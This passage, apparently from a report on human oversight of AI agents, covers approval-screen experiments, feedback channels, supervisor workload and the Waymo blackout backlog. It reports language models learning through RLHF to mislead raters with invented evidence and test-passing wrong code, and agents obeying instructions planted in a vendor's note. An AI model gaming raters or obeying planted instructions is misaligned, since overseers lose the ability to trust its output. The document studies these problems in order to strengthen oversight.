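For h, take the 13.6% that professional testers achieved in Anthropic's experiment. The other inputs are illustrative. Suppose that one action in 500 is harmful (p = 0.002), that people refuse 3% of harmless actions, and that a wrong refusal costs $1. Reviewing a request for 15 seconds costs about $0.42 if the person's time is worth $100 an hour. Then

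0.002 × 0.136 × L > 0.998 × 0.03 × $1 + $0.42

and L must exceed about $1,650. A request before deleting a scratch file would fail this test, while a request before sending customers' records to a stranger would probably pass. The threshold moves a great deal when one input changes.

| Change to the example | Loss must exceed |
|---|---|
| None | $1,650 |
| People catch 50% of harmful actions | $450 |
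| People catch 5% | $4,500 |
| 10% of the requests concern harmful actions | $33 |
| Each review costs four times as much | $6,290 |
| A wrong refusal costs $100 | $12,550 |

In practice, the inputs depend on one another. Reviewers may catch more if they take longer, but less if many requests tire them. A request that would be worthwhile by itself can therefore do harm if it lowers the catch rate for the others.

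L includes only the loss that a refusal prevents. If the user can restore a deleted file from the trash, L is just the trouble of restoring it. If the agent responds to a refusal by finding another way to do the same thing, L may be close to zero.

The formula compares asking with allowing everything, but the designer could also forbid the action. In the first example, with a possible loss of $1,650, forbidding all such actions would avoid an average loss of $3.30 per action and cost about $1 in blocked work. Asking would only break even. Asking makes more sense when blocking harmless actions would be expensive. If each harmless action that doesn't go ahead costs $100, asking is the best of the three options for losses between roughly $12,550 and $55,800. Sending files to an auditor may well be such an action, because the user can't finish the job without it.

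### Four principles for the request itself

A designer can also make a request more worthwhile by raising the catch rate. Hossain and colleagues designed their approval screen around the consequence of the action, following four principles. In the invoice case, they work like this:

- **Restate the user's intent.** The screen quotes the original restriction, "summary totals only", so the user doesn't have to remember it.
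- **Bind the approval to the exact action.** The screen shows the tool, the file and the recipient as trusted software recorded them, not as the agent describes them. If any of these change after the user says yes, the software checks again. Otherwise, an agent could get approval for one file and send another.
- **State the combined consequence.** Just above the buttons, one statement explains that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. It doesn't call this a violation, because that judgment is the user's.
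- **Keep every claim checkable.** The screen highlights the two recorded steps behind the statement, and the user can open them. If part of the record is missing, the screen shows the gap.

To produce the statement, the software tracks where each file came from. When the agent writes a file, the software records its origins as those of everything the agent read to make it. This avoids losing track of sensitive data, but it can list too many origins. A file of correct totals is also calculated from the invoices, so its recorded origins could include the raw rows. The link to the recorded steps is therefore important, because the user would still have to know whether the agent copied the rows or added them up.

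### The experiment on approval by consequence

Hossain and colleagues tested the design with 80 unpaid volunteers, who made 960 decisions in total. Each person used one of four screens to judge six harmful and six harmless requests. The ordinary prompt gave a short description of the action. A second screen added the exact details of the tool call, such as the file and the recipient. The full log added the user's original restriction and every recorded event in chronological order. The consequence screen contained the same facts as the full log but organised them by the four principles.

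| Screen | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Questions about the action answered correctly | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Organised by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Organising the same facts by consequence was associated with a further drop in harmful approvals, from 32.5% to 24.2%, but this may be due to chance. The adjusted difference is 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point decrease to a 3.8-point increase.

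However, people took twice as long with the consequence screen as with the ordinary prompt, and they refused more harmless requests. But they were also better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The d′ score, which measures this ability separately from a general tendency to refuse, rose from about 1.3 with the ordinary prompt to 1.6 with the full log and 1.8 with the consequence screen. People's confidence also matched their accuracy somewhat better with the consequence screen than with the log, whereas the trace summary that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested made people more confident when they were wrong.

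The value test shows when the extra time is worthwhile. The next table uses the catch rates, refusal rates and times from this experiment. It again assumes, for illustration, that one request in 500 is harmful, a wrong refusal costs $1 and an hour of review costs $100.

| Screen | Loss must exceed | Average gain per request if the loss is $1,000 | Average gain per request if the loss is $10,000 |
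|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | $600 | $0.36 | $8.46 |
| Full log | $890 | $0.15 | $12.30 |
| Organised by consequence | $700 | $0.45 | $14.10 |

The ordinary prompt does best for losses of $600 to about $860 because it is quick, and the consequence screen does best for larger losses. The full log is a poor choice for moderate losses because people spend the most time on it, but it is much better than the ordinary prompt for large ones. An agent could therefore use the ordinary prompt for moderately risky actions and the consequence screen for the few that could do serious harm.

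The dollar thresholds are probably too low, because half of the requests in the experiment were harmful, and people who see one harmful request in 500 are likely to catch a smaller share. The volunteers also had nothing at stake. The comparison between the log and the consequence screen is even less certain, because the difference between them may be due to chance.

The consequence screen did no better than the log when a violation depended on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with it, the same number as with the log. One statement may be too short to explain how data passed through several files, so Hossain and colleagues suggest adding a small diagram or a step-by-step account. They also showed people only correct statements. An incorrect one could be persuasive, and they propose testing whether reviewers would notice the error.

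### Leaving the clear cases to software

The software that produces the consequence statement can also block actions by itself. Hossain and colleagues tested this with two small open-weight models acting as agents, each in 120 runs containing an attack. Blocking reduced the number of runs in which an agent carried out a forbidden action from 52 to 6 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for the other. In another 120 harmless runs, it reduced the number of completed tasks only slightly, from 104 to 100 for one agent and from 110 to 106 for the other.

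Without the user's own restriction, the software detected only 38% of multi-step violations, down from 86%, and its false alarms rose from 5 to 15 in 120 harmless cases. General warnings about sensitive actions are therefore a poor substitute for comparing an action with what the user asked for. The software also needs a complete record. When part of the record was missing, it detected only 64% of multi-step violations, and blocking every uncertain case reduced the share of harmless tasks completed to 77%.

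Hossain and colleagues suggest sending uncertain cases to a person and stating what evidence is missing. In their test, the software marked 6 of 120 violations and 2 of 120 harmless actions as uncertain. If one action in 500 were harmful and these rates held, a person would receive about 17 requests per 1,000 actions. Roughly 0.6% of those requests would involve harmful actions, three times the share among all actions, so the loss needed to justify a request would fall from $1,650 to about $550. These figures are only a rough guide because the counts are very small. The software also classified 7 of the 120 violations as allowed, so no person would receive a request about them.

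## What must happen to a supervisor's feedback?

Refusing a harmful request stops one action, but the agent may make the same mistake next month. To prevent this, the supervisor's judgment has to reach the system in a form that changes its later behaviour. The invoice user could give the agent feedback in several forms:

- A correction replaces the raw rows in report.csv with totals. It shows what was right in this case but not why.
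- A rating, such as a thumbs down, takes a second but doesn't identify the fault.
- A demonstration is a report that the user makes by hand for the agent to imitate. It shows how to do the task but may not show what to avoid.
- A written rule, such as "text in a vendor's note is never an instruction", covers cases that haven't happened yet, but the agent may misinterpret it.

The supervisor also needs to find out what the feedback changed and whether the judgment behind it was right. Feedback can have its intended effect even when the judgment was wrong. For example, if the user teaches the agent a bad rule, a test may show that the agent now follows it perfectly.

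### How far a correction can reach

A correction can affect one output, the rest of a session, every future session that uses the same instructions, or the model itself. The times in the table are rough estimates.

| Reach | Who must act | Time until it takes effect | How the supervisor can verify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| This output | The user | Seconds to minutes | Open the corrected file |
| This session | The user, by telling the agent | The agent's next step | Watch the agent handle a similar case |
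| Stored instructions | Whoever controls the agent's instruction file or system prompt | Minutes, or weeks if somebody has to approve the change | Repeat the old case in a new session |
| Retraining | The developer | Often weeks or months for a large model | Compare the old and new models on the same cases |

Suppose the invoice user notices the raw rows and replaces them with totals. The auditor gets the right file, but the agent will treat the next vendor's note the same way.

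The user then tells the agent to ignore instructions in vendors' notes. This can protect the remaining invoices in the session, as long as the instruction stays in the model's context. Summer Yue believed her agent had lost her instruction when the software compressed older text. Asking the agent whether it remembers the rule is a weak test, because it may repeat the rule and still break it. A better test is to give the agent a harmless note that contains an instruction and see whether it follows it.

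The user adds the rule to the agent's instruction file so that it applies in later sessions. If the company manages the agent centrally, the user has to persuade an administrator to add it. The user can check the change by starting a new session with the original vendor's note. They should also try some ordinary notes, because the agent may now ignore all notes and miss a purchase order number that it needs.

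Finally, the user reports the problem to the model's developer. The developer may turn the report into training examples, combine these with many others and release a new model. The user can run the old case again, but a better result wouldn't prove that their report helped, since the developer probably changed much else. The new model may also have learned to recognise that particular attack, so the test should include notes with different wording.

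A mistaken correction does more damage the more widely it applies. A user's wrong edit to one file may affect only that file, but a bad rule in the instruction file affects every later run. The interface should therefore show how widely a correction will apply before the user confirms it, and let them withdraw it afterwards.

### Correcting a model through its explanation

A simple model can be retrained quickly. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) presents EluciDebug, a program that sorts messages into folders and retrains itself after every correction. It shows which words led to each prediction, with bars showing how strongly each word counts toward each folder. Users can correct the model by editing this explanation, adding or removing words and dragging the bars up or down.

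The program estimates how likely a word is to appear in a folder's messages:

probability = (times the word appears + v) / (all words in the folder's messages + V)

Here v is the number of imaginary extra appearances of the word, normally 1, and V is the total of v over all words. The user raises v by dragging a bar up. Suppose that "puck" appears twice among 100 words in the hockey folder, and that the program's vocabulary has 50 words. The estimate is (2 + 1) / (100 + 50), or 2%. If the user raises v for "puck" to 10, the estimate becomes 12 / 159, or about 7.5%.

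This correction would have less effect as the folder grew. If the word appeared 20 times among 1,000, the estimate would be 30 / 1,059, or 2.8%, close to the 2% it would have been without the user's help. EluciDebug therefore increases v and V in proportion to the real counts, which keeps the estimate at 7.5%. Kulesza and colleagues made it a principle that a system should always honour feedback, because people stop giving it if the system seems to disregard it.

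Seventy-seven people with little or no programming experience took part in a test of the program. Each had 30 minutes to improve a model that had learned from only ten messages about hockey and baseball. Forty of them could see and edit the explanations as well as sort messages into the right folder, while the other 37 could only sort messages.

| | Sorting only | Sorting and editing explanations |
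|---|---|---|
| Messages sorted, on average | 182 | 47 |
| Final score, using a short list of words | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Final score, using every word in the sorted messages | 0.94 | 0.87 |

The score, called F1, runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's positive predictions that are right with the share of real positives it finds. When the models used only the short list of words that participants saw, each action by someone who could edit explanations improved the model about twice as much as an action by someone who could only sort messages. But when the researchers later let the models use every word, the sorting-only group's models did better because that group had supplied almost four times as many examples. Editing explanations is therefore most useful when examples are scarce, as when an agent has made a serious mistake only once. People who could edit also scored 52% higher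 on a test of how the model worked.

EluciDebug showed people what each correction had done. Arrows marked every prediction whose confidence had risen or fallen, and a grey background marked messages that had moved to the other topic. An undo button let people reverse any number of changes to the words.

An agent built on a language model has no list of words whose weights a user can adjust by dragging bars. The user can edit the reason the agent gives for an action, but the edit may not change the process that produced the action. The design principles transfer better than the mechanism. For example, an agent's interface could still offer undo and show which of last month's invoices the agent would handle differently under a new rule.

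### People expect systems to learn from mistakes

Many people assume that a system will improve even if nobody corrects it. In *No Explainability without Accountability* (2020), Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues asked people to review 20 emails that a model had sorted into hockey and baseball. Some saw the three words that most influenced each decision. Some could also give feedback, either the right label or three words the model should use. The researchers ran the experiment twice, with 180 people each time, first with a model that was about 76% accurate and then with one about 94% accurate.

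With the weaker model, explanations made people more frustrated and less trusting, while being able to respond had the opposite effect. People who saw explanations but could not respond had the worst experience, but neither effect seemed to change the size of the other. Comments suggested that people were mostly frustrated by the poor quality that the explanations revealed. Lower trust may be an improvement for a supervisor, since the model gets a quarter of its cases wrong.

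It is hard to tell a model what to change without knowing what it does now. With the better model, neither explanations nor feedback clearly affected frustration. But people trusted the model less when they had to name important words without seeing an explanation than when they were given neither the task nor an explanation.

Smith-Renner and colleagues also showed people an email that the weaker model had mislabeled and asked how the model would label it now. The table gives the share who expected the correct label.

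| | No way to respond | Gave the right label | Named important words |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 63% | 80% | 90% |
| Explanation | 43% | 86% | 73% |

Of those who had given the model no feedback, 53% still expected it to correct its error. One wrote that it would "take what it did wrong, learn from it". A supervisor with this belief has little reason to report a mistake or check for it next time. An interface can prevent the misunderstanding by stating what happens to a correction, for example "This changes one file. The agent will not remember it."

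The model did not use the feedback during the experiment. When the researchers applied it afterward, the model's accuracy rose from 76.5% to an average of 83.6% with corrected labels and 86.2% with suggested words.

### Does giving feedback lower trust?

People who correct a system may come to think worse of it. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) showed 153 people 90 photographs in which a system had supposedly drawn boxes around human faces. One group corrected the boxes and believed the system would learn from the corrections after each of three rounds. The other group only marked each result as right or wrong and expected the answers to go to the researchers.

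The researchers had in fact drawn the boxes in advance. Everyone saw 18 errors, but the system's accuracy rose from 70% to 90% for some participants, stayed at 80% for others and fell from 90% to 70% for the rest. People who fixed the boxes gave lower estimates of the system's accuracy and trusted it less, even when it improved. Honeycutt and colleagues suspect that the effort of fixing the errors made those errors easier to remember. The effects were small, accounting for roughly 4% of the variation in accuracy estimates and 5% of the variation in trust.

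A follow-up, *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026), makes the result less certain. It tested the effects of fixing boxes and of believing that the system was learning separately, combining new participants with two groups from the 2020 experiment. Neither factor had a statistically significant effect on trust or estimated accuracy, although the abstract reports that both fell. The only significant effect of fixing boxes was that people thought the system had changed more for the worse.

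Two more experiments used a program that labelled textbook passages as history or computer science. Some participants gave no feedback, some corrected the label, and some both corrected the label and chose the words the program should have based it on. Again, feedback had no significant effect on trust or estimated accuracy. But in all three experiments, people thought accuracy had changed when it had not.

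| Task | Participants | Real accuracy | Estimated accuracy over three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces in photographs | 107 | 80% throughout | Fell |
| Textbook passages in a fixed order | 144 | 80% throughout | Rose |
| Textbook passages in varied order | 94 | 80% throughout | Rose |

Honeycutt and colleagues think the direction depends on whether feedback has one right answer, as with faces, or involves opinion, as with important words. That can't be the whole explanation, because estimates also rose among people who gave no feedback on the passages. The tasks differed in other ways, such as how obvious the errors were.

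A supervisor's impression that an agent has improved is poor evidence that a correction worked. In the face experiment, researchers told some participants that the system was learning. Those participants mildly agreed, at 4.7 out of 7 on average, that it was using their feedback correctly, although it wasn't using their feedback at all. An interface should therefore compare the system's behaviour on the same cases before and after a correction. For example, the invoice agent could process ten notes containing planted instructions under both the old and new rules, and report how many of the instructions it obeyed each time.

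### Ratings can reward errors that raters miss

Feedback can also make a system worse if the supervisor has misjudged its output. This is a particular problem for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train language models. People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developer then trains the first model to get high predicted ratings. This training favors correct answers only to the extent that the raters can tell they are correct.

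Suppose raters approve 90% of correct answers, 60% of wrong answers with a persuasive argument and 30% of wrong answers with a weak one. If a model doesn't know the answer, it can double its approval rate by arguing more persuasively. Training on this feedback will then favour persuasive arguments for wrong answers, even though developers don't intend it.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens with ordinary training methods. They trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. For the questions, they used two reward models, one trained on general preferences between chatbot answers and the other on judgments of answers to this kind of question. For the programs, they had too few ratings to train a reward model, so they imitated how people check code. Because their raters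 wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests.

They then recruited 35 people to judge answers and 10 students with programming experience to judge programs. The raters had three minutes for each answer and ten minutes for each program. They did not know whether an output came from before or after the training, and they earned more for correct judgments.

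| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 53% → 30% |
| Questions, task-specific judgments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 59% → 35% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 18 points lower |

The share of correct outputs barely changed, but the trained models had become better at getting approval, and raters caught a much smaller share of the wrong outputs. Raters also became more confident when they accepted wrong outputs. Some answers now cited selective or invented evidence, and some wrong programs were harder to read yet passed every test the raters wrote.

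The time limits probably made the problem worse, since three minutes isn't long for a passage of several thousand words, but a supervisor with fifty permission prompts a day has even less time for each. The models were also much smaller than current ones, though larger models may be more persuasive. Automatic penalties can have a similar effect, as when Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning led a model to mention fewer of its shortcuts.

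Using approvals as training data would be risky for the same reason. If the invoice user approves every report that looks like totals, training on those approvals would reward the agent for reports whose raw rows are hard to notice. Approvals given out of fatigue would add to the risk. A developer can reduce it by giving raters better evidence and more time and, where possible, by waiting for the outcome, because an approval that the auditor later confirms was right is much better training data than an unconfirmed one.

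### Twelve considerations for the supervisor's work

Good feedback also depends on people staying attentive, and they may stop if their effort seems pointless. In the grading workshops described earlier, Faas and colleagues combined what participants wanted with SMART, a model from organisational psychology, to derive twelve considerations for designers of oversight interfaces. SMART stands for five features of good work: stimulating, mastery, autonomous, relational and tolerable.

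| Feature of the work | Considerations | Example from the workshops |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulating | 1. Variety of skills; 2. Meaningful contribution | A separate area for students close to failing |
| Mastery | 3. Understanding the AI; 4. Understanding one's role; 5. Feedback on progress and on the effects of interventions | Statistics that show how a new grading instruction changes everyone's marks |
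| Autonomous | 6. Choice of when to work; 7. Choice of how to work | Sorting and grouping tests to decide what to review |
| Relational | 8. Contact with peers; 9. Contact with the people affected; 10. Relationship to the AI | A "Board of Shame" for sharing odd answers with other supervisors |
| Tolerable | 11. A manageable load; 12. Clear division of work with the AI | Asking the AI to grade again instead of changing marks by hand |

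The fifth consideration is what information the supervisor gets back. Participants wanted progress bars, and the researchers suggest also showing how many errors a supervisor found and how many students passed as a result. In the last example in the table, a supervisor can correct many answers at once by giving the grading system a new instruction.

The considerations can conflict. Showing supervisors how many tests they have not reviewed lets them track their progress, but it may push them back into grading every test themselves. Some participants wanted to talk to an AI with a human or animal character. This might make the work less lonely, but the researchers warn that it could also make people rely on the AI too much. They offer the considerations as points to think about rather than rules.

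### Eight tutors and a learning assistant

The considerations came from short workshops, so they needed testing in a real job. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. An AI assistant helped 159 students with exercises, in 2,493 interactions. Besides teaching and grading, the tutors had to read at least five anonymised conversations a week and comment on how the assistant should have behaved.

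The comments did not reach the assistant for two months because the lecturer first wanted to know whether they were good enough to use. This was a sensible precaution, but the tutors saw no result from their work and objected that the time seemed wasted. One said they "don't know whether it helps". They also found the work repetitive and missed the contact with students that they valued in the rest of their job. They did not find it too demanding, and they had enough freedom in how to do it.

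In week 9, the researchers turned recurring comments into a new system prompt, the assistant's standing instructions. The new instructions were to keep explanations of context short and to give away less in hints. At the same time, the researchers added five features to the tutors' interface.

| Change | What it offered | How it went |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation filter | Choosing conversations by length and other criteria | Tutors valued the control, and some found the work less monotonous |
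| Peer sharing | Posting a conversation for other tutors to discuss | It created "a sense of community" |
| Feedback inbox | Comments on the tutor's own judgments | Useful, but one tutor wanted it more often and in real time |
| New assistant behaviour | A visible result of past comments | At least one tutor noticed, but the tutors wanted continuing changes |
| Save for later | Storing a conversation | Tutors said little about it, though one used it to get advice from colleagues |
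| Student messages | Writing directly to a student | It made some interventions clearer, but students could not reply |

In the questionnaires, seven of the eight tutors reported a greater sense of mastery after the changes, and the eighth reported no difference. But all except one felt equally or less connected to other people, even though they praised peer sharing. The researchers suggest that the feature may have made them notice what was missing. The tutors also remained unsure whether their comments mattered, apparently because one update in three months was too little for them to connect a comment with a change.

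The tutors also lacked an agreed standard. One realised they had criticised something in one conversation and taken the opposite view in another. Others asked for guidance so that everyone would judge alike. If one tutor wants shorter hints and another wants fuller ones, whoever writes the system prompt has to choose between them. Faas and colleagues argue that an interface can display a standard and show where tutors disagree, but the teaching team has to decide the standard. In the invoice case, the user stated a clear standard, "summary totals only", but most of an assistant's behaviour has no such standard.

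This study is good evidence about what long-term oversight can feel like, but weak evidence about which features help. Only eight tutors used the new interface, for about three weeks, and all the changes were introduced together. The study also did not measure whether the tutors found more of the assistant's errors. Still, the tutors' main complaint was about something no screen could fix by itself, since the message "your comment changed the assistant" is useful only if somebody has changed the assistant.

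### Learning whether past judgments were right

A supervisor also needs to learn how well they judge. A person is well calibrated if their confidence matches their accuracy. For example, they are right in about 80% of the cases where they feel 80% sure. A supervisor who is right in only 60% of those cases should check more or ask for a second opinion, but they can't know they need to unless they learn the outcomes.

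In ordinary work, supervisors learn the outcomes of only some of their decisions. In the invented month of 1,000 requests, the supervisor blocked 15 of the 20 harmful requests and 49 harmless ones. Suppose only one of the five harmful requests they approved is ever discovered. If nobody tells the supervisor that most of the blocked requests were harmless, they may count 64 catches and one miss, and believe their catch rate is 98% when it is actually 75%.

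Supervisors have no reason to become stricter if they never hear about their harmful approvals, or more lenient if they never hear about their needless refusals. Harmful approvals usually come to light later than needless refusals, so supervisors are probably pushed towards leniency.

Confidence can't replace this information, because people can feel most confident when they miss an error, as they did with Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' new trace display.

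An interface can help by linking each decision to what happened later. For a refused request, somebody can check what the file contained and record whether the refusal was necessary. For an approved one, the record should distinguish "confirmed harmless" from "no complaint so far", because a lack of complaints is weak evidence that nothing went wrong. Checking a few approvals at random isn't enough to find rare errors. In the invented month, a sample of 100 of the 936 approved requests would include a harmful one at most about half the time, so reviewers should also check the approvals where a mistake would do the most harm.

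The interface should also keep a copy of the screen the supervisor saw when deciding. When the auditor mentions the raw rows three weeks later, the supervisor can check whether the request showed them. If it did, the supervisor may need to read more carefully, but if it showed only a file name and a recipient, the developer needs to change the request.

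## How many systems can one person supervise?

A person who supervises several systems has to divide their attention between them. Research on robot teams offers a simple estimate of how many systems one person can handle.

### The fan-out estimate

Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* uses the term fan-out for the number of robots one person can operate effectively at once. Fan-out depends on how long a robot can work without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level (neglect time) and how long the person then needs to get it working well again (interaction time).

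fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose an AI agent runs for 10 minutes unattended and then needs 2 minutes of a person's time. During those 10 minutes, the person can help five other agents for 2 minutes each, so the fan-out, or the number of agents one person can supervise, is 10 / 2 + 1 = 6.

Six is an upper limit because it assumes that the person never gets a break and that each agent needs help just as the person finishes with the previous one. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which performance dropped significantly when operators were busy more than 70% of the time. At a 70% limit, the person could supervise only four of these agents.

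The 2-minute interaction time may also be too low. Interaction time includes choosing which robot to help, understanding its situation, planning what to do and giving the instruction. Olsen and Goodrich think that understanding the situation probably limits fan-out the most, and that it takes longer as the number of robots grows. An interaction time measured with one agent may therefore be too low for each of six.

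The equation can also help reveal this hidden overhead. Interaction time equals neglect time divided by (fan-out − 1), so a person who can manage only four of these agents effectively spends 3 minutes and 20 seconds on each. The extra 80 seconds probably go mostly to switching between agents.

Neglect time also varies. A robot in a more cluttered area gets stuck sooner, and people who distrust a robot intervene earlier. A designer can raise neglect time by slowing the robot down, which increases fan-out without getting more work done.

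### Waiting in line and waiting unnoticed

The basic estimate assumes that a robot gets help as soon as it needs it. Cummings and Mitchell added the time it spends waiting, either because the operator is busy with another robot or because the operator hasn't noticed the problem:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each agent in the example waits 1 minute in a queue and goes unnoticed for 2 more minutes, fan-out falls from 6 to 3 (10 / 5 + 1).

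Cummings and Mitchell measured these waits in an experiment with the same design as the veto experiment described earlier. Twelve people each supervised four simulated drones in two 30-minute missions, one with 7 events that required a new plan and one with 13.

| Source of delay | Average |
|---|---|
| The operator was working on the drone's problem | 82 s |
| The drone was in a queue behind another one | 35 s |
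| The operator had not noticed that the drone needed help | 264 s |

Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of the delay in the easier mission and 72% in the harder one. In the harder mission, including all the delay lowered the estimated number of systems one person could supervise by 36% to 67%, depending on the software. The drop was smallest when the operator only had to veto mistakes.

One version of the software recommended schedule changes to reduce the operator's workload. But in the harder mission, operators became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they overlooked drones that needed help, and long queues formed.

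With only three people per version, the percentages are rough. The formula also treats waiting as taking up the operator's time, although the operator can help another drone meanwhile. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as an upper limit, not a prediction. They could not separately measure how long people took to regain awareness after switching drones, because mouse clicks showed which drone a person had selected but not when the person understood its situation.

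### From request rate to staff

When systems ask for help, the workload is easier to calculate:

load = requests per hour × handling time in hours

Suppose 300 driverless vehicles each send one request an hour, and each answer takes 30 seconds. Answering them takes 2.5 hours of work every hour, which occupies 2.5 operators full time. If each vehicle sends a request every five minutes instead, the 3,600 requests an hour occupy 30 operators.

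The load is the minimum number of staff, but a company needs more to keep waits short. The next table uses a standard call-centre planning formula, which assumes that requests arrive independently and vary in how long they take.

| Operators for a load of 2.5 | Requests that have to wait | Average wait over all requests |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70% | 42 s |
| 4 | 32% | 6 s |
| 5 | 13% | 2 s |

Five operators therefore seem ample unless one event causes every vehicle to need help at once, in which case the formula fails. If all 300 vehicles start needing an answer after every five minutes of driving, five operators can answer only 10 requests a minute. Within about ten minutes, more than 200 vehicles would be stopped. The number would level off at about 250, and each vehicle would wait almost 25 minutes for a 30-second answer.

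### The San Francisco blackout

Something similar happened to Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, on 20 December 2025. A substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog. Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution when it was starting out, and had not yet adapted them to the size of its fleet.

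According to Waymo's (2026) filing with California's utilities regulator, the first traffic signals failed around noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests from the cars rose well above their usual volume and answers slowed. Some cars stayed at intersections while they waited, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Staff or emergency workers had to move the car in the remaining cases. Waymo points out that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so how many the backlog caused is unknown.

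*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes some of the consequences. An ambulance arrived 40 minutes late after a stationary Waymo car blocked its way, and a public transit vehicle lost 41 minutes. Waymo cars also got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. The same event had overloaded the hotline, which became a second queue just as the city needed Waymo to clear the first.

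The city's Board of Supervisors held a committee hearing on 2 March 2026. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that Waymo apologised and said the surge in requests had slowed its responses to both its cars and the hotline. City officials called the response times unacceptable, and both sides agreed that Waymo relied too much on emergency workers to move its cars. Waymo would not disclose how long the cars had blocked traffic, how many remote operators it had for its fleet, or when it would expand its capacity.

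Waymo has added an alert that warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. Staff can now also mark a whole region as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. Waymo also gave hotline dispatchers more training and set up a system for prioritizing problems.

Two weeks before the hearing, Waymo reported in *Advice, not control* (2026) that about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide on 17 February for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles each. These assistants answer requests from the vehicles and do not watch them continuously. If each answer took 30 seconds, 70 assistants working without a break could answer each vehicle about once every 21 minutes. Whether that is enough depends on how often the vehicles ask for help. All seven companies questioned for *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, refused to disclose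 this.

The fleet has since grown by half. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts it at 4,488 vehicles on 30 November. Waymo may have hired more assistants too, so dividing the new fleet size by the old number of assistants would be misleading.

### Several AI agents at once

People who run AI agents in parallel usually run only a few at once. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experienced developers and researchers who regularly ran coding agents in parallel. Three sessions at once was the most common arrangement. Each person's maximum in their usual setup ranged from three to eight sessions, although one person could hand small, separate problems to 20 sessions in the cloud.

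Fan-out gives numbers of this size for short tasks. The median stretch of work in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds in the Anthropic data described earlier. If the user needs 30 seconds to read the result and reply, fan-out is 45 / 30 + 1 = 2.5. The comparison is rough because people who run agents in parallel may choose longer tasks.

The developers also described the same kinds of waits that Cummings and Mitchell measured. They would return to a session and find it had been stuck on a question or an error for some time. One developer went back to a window and could not remember or find what they had told the agent to do. Another found that when agents worked on overlapping code, reconciling the results took longer than doing the tasks one after another.

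A short neglect time may also be hard to use. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) describes how an agent's user is often idle for a brief period of unknown length, while most oversight tools are designed for users who have time for a proper inspection. Ten one-minute gaps are probably less useful than one ten-minute gap, though the two count the same in the fan-out equation.

Long and colleagues built a tool to help with these problems. It plans which tasks can run in parallel, keeps a summary of each session, and has a dashboard that highlights agents waiting for an answer. Sixteen developers did similar short coding tasks with and without it. With the tool, they completed tasks at a 63% higher rate and supervised one more agent on average at their busiest moment. They also reported that keeping track took less effort, but they did not feel significantly more in control, or more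 successful at redirecting the agents.

This result points to a limit of fan-out, which measures how many agents a person can keep working, not how many errors they catch. If the supervisor in the first example approves everything after a glance and spends 1 minute on each agent instead of 2, fan-out rises from 6 to 11. An agent that has made a hidden mistake doesn't appear to need help. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the general problem "oversight saturation" and warns that it can exist long before anything visibly fails.

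Even one agent can write faster than a person can read. Long and colleagues cite measurements in which coding agents wrote 34 to 47 tokens (pieces of words) a second, while an adult reads about 5. Reading everything from an agent that writes continuously would take six to nine people, so anyone who supervises several agents has to check their output selectively.

How much people need to check depends on more than a system's accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. One likely reason is that the second system was better at identifying the cases it would get wrong.

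### Reducing the load or making it safer to wait

Suppose a supervisor gets 20 requests an hour and spends 1 minute recalling the context of each and 2 minutes deciding. The requests fill the whole hour. The table compares four remedies, again with invented numbers.

| Remedy | Work per hour | Benefit | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
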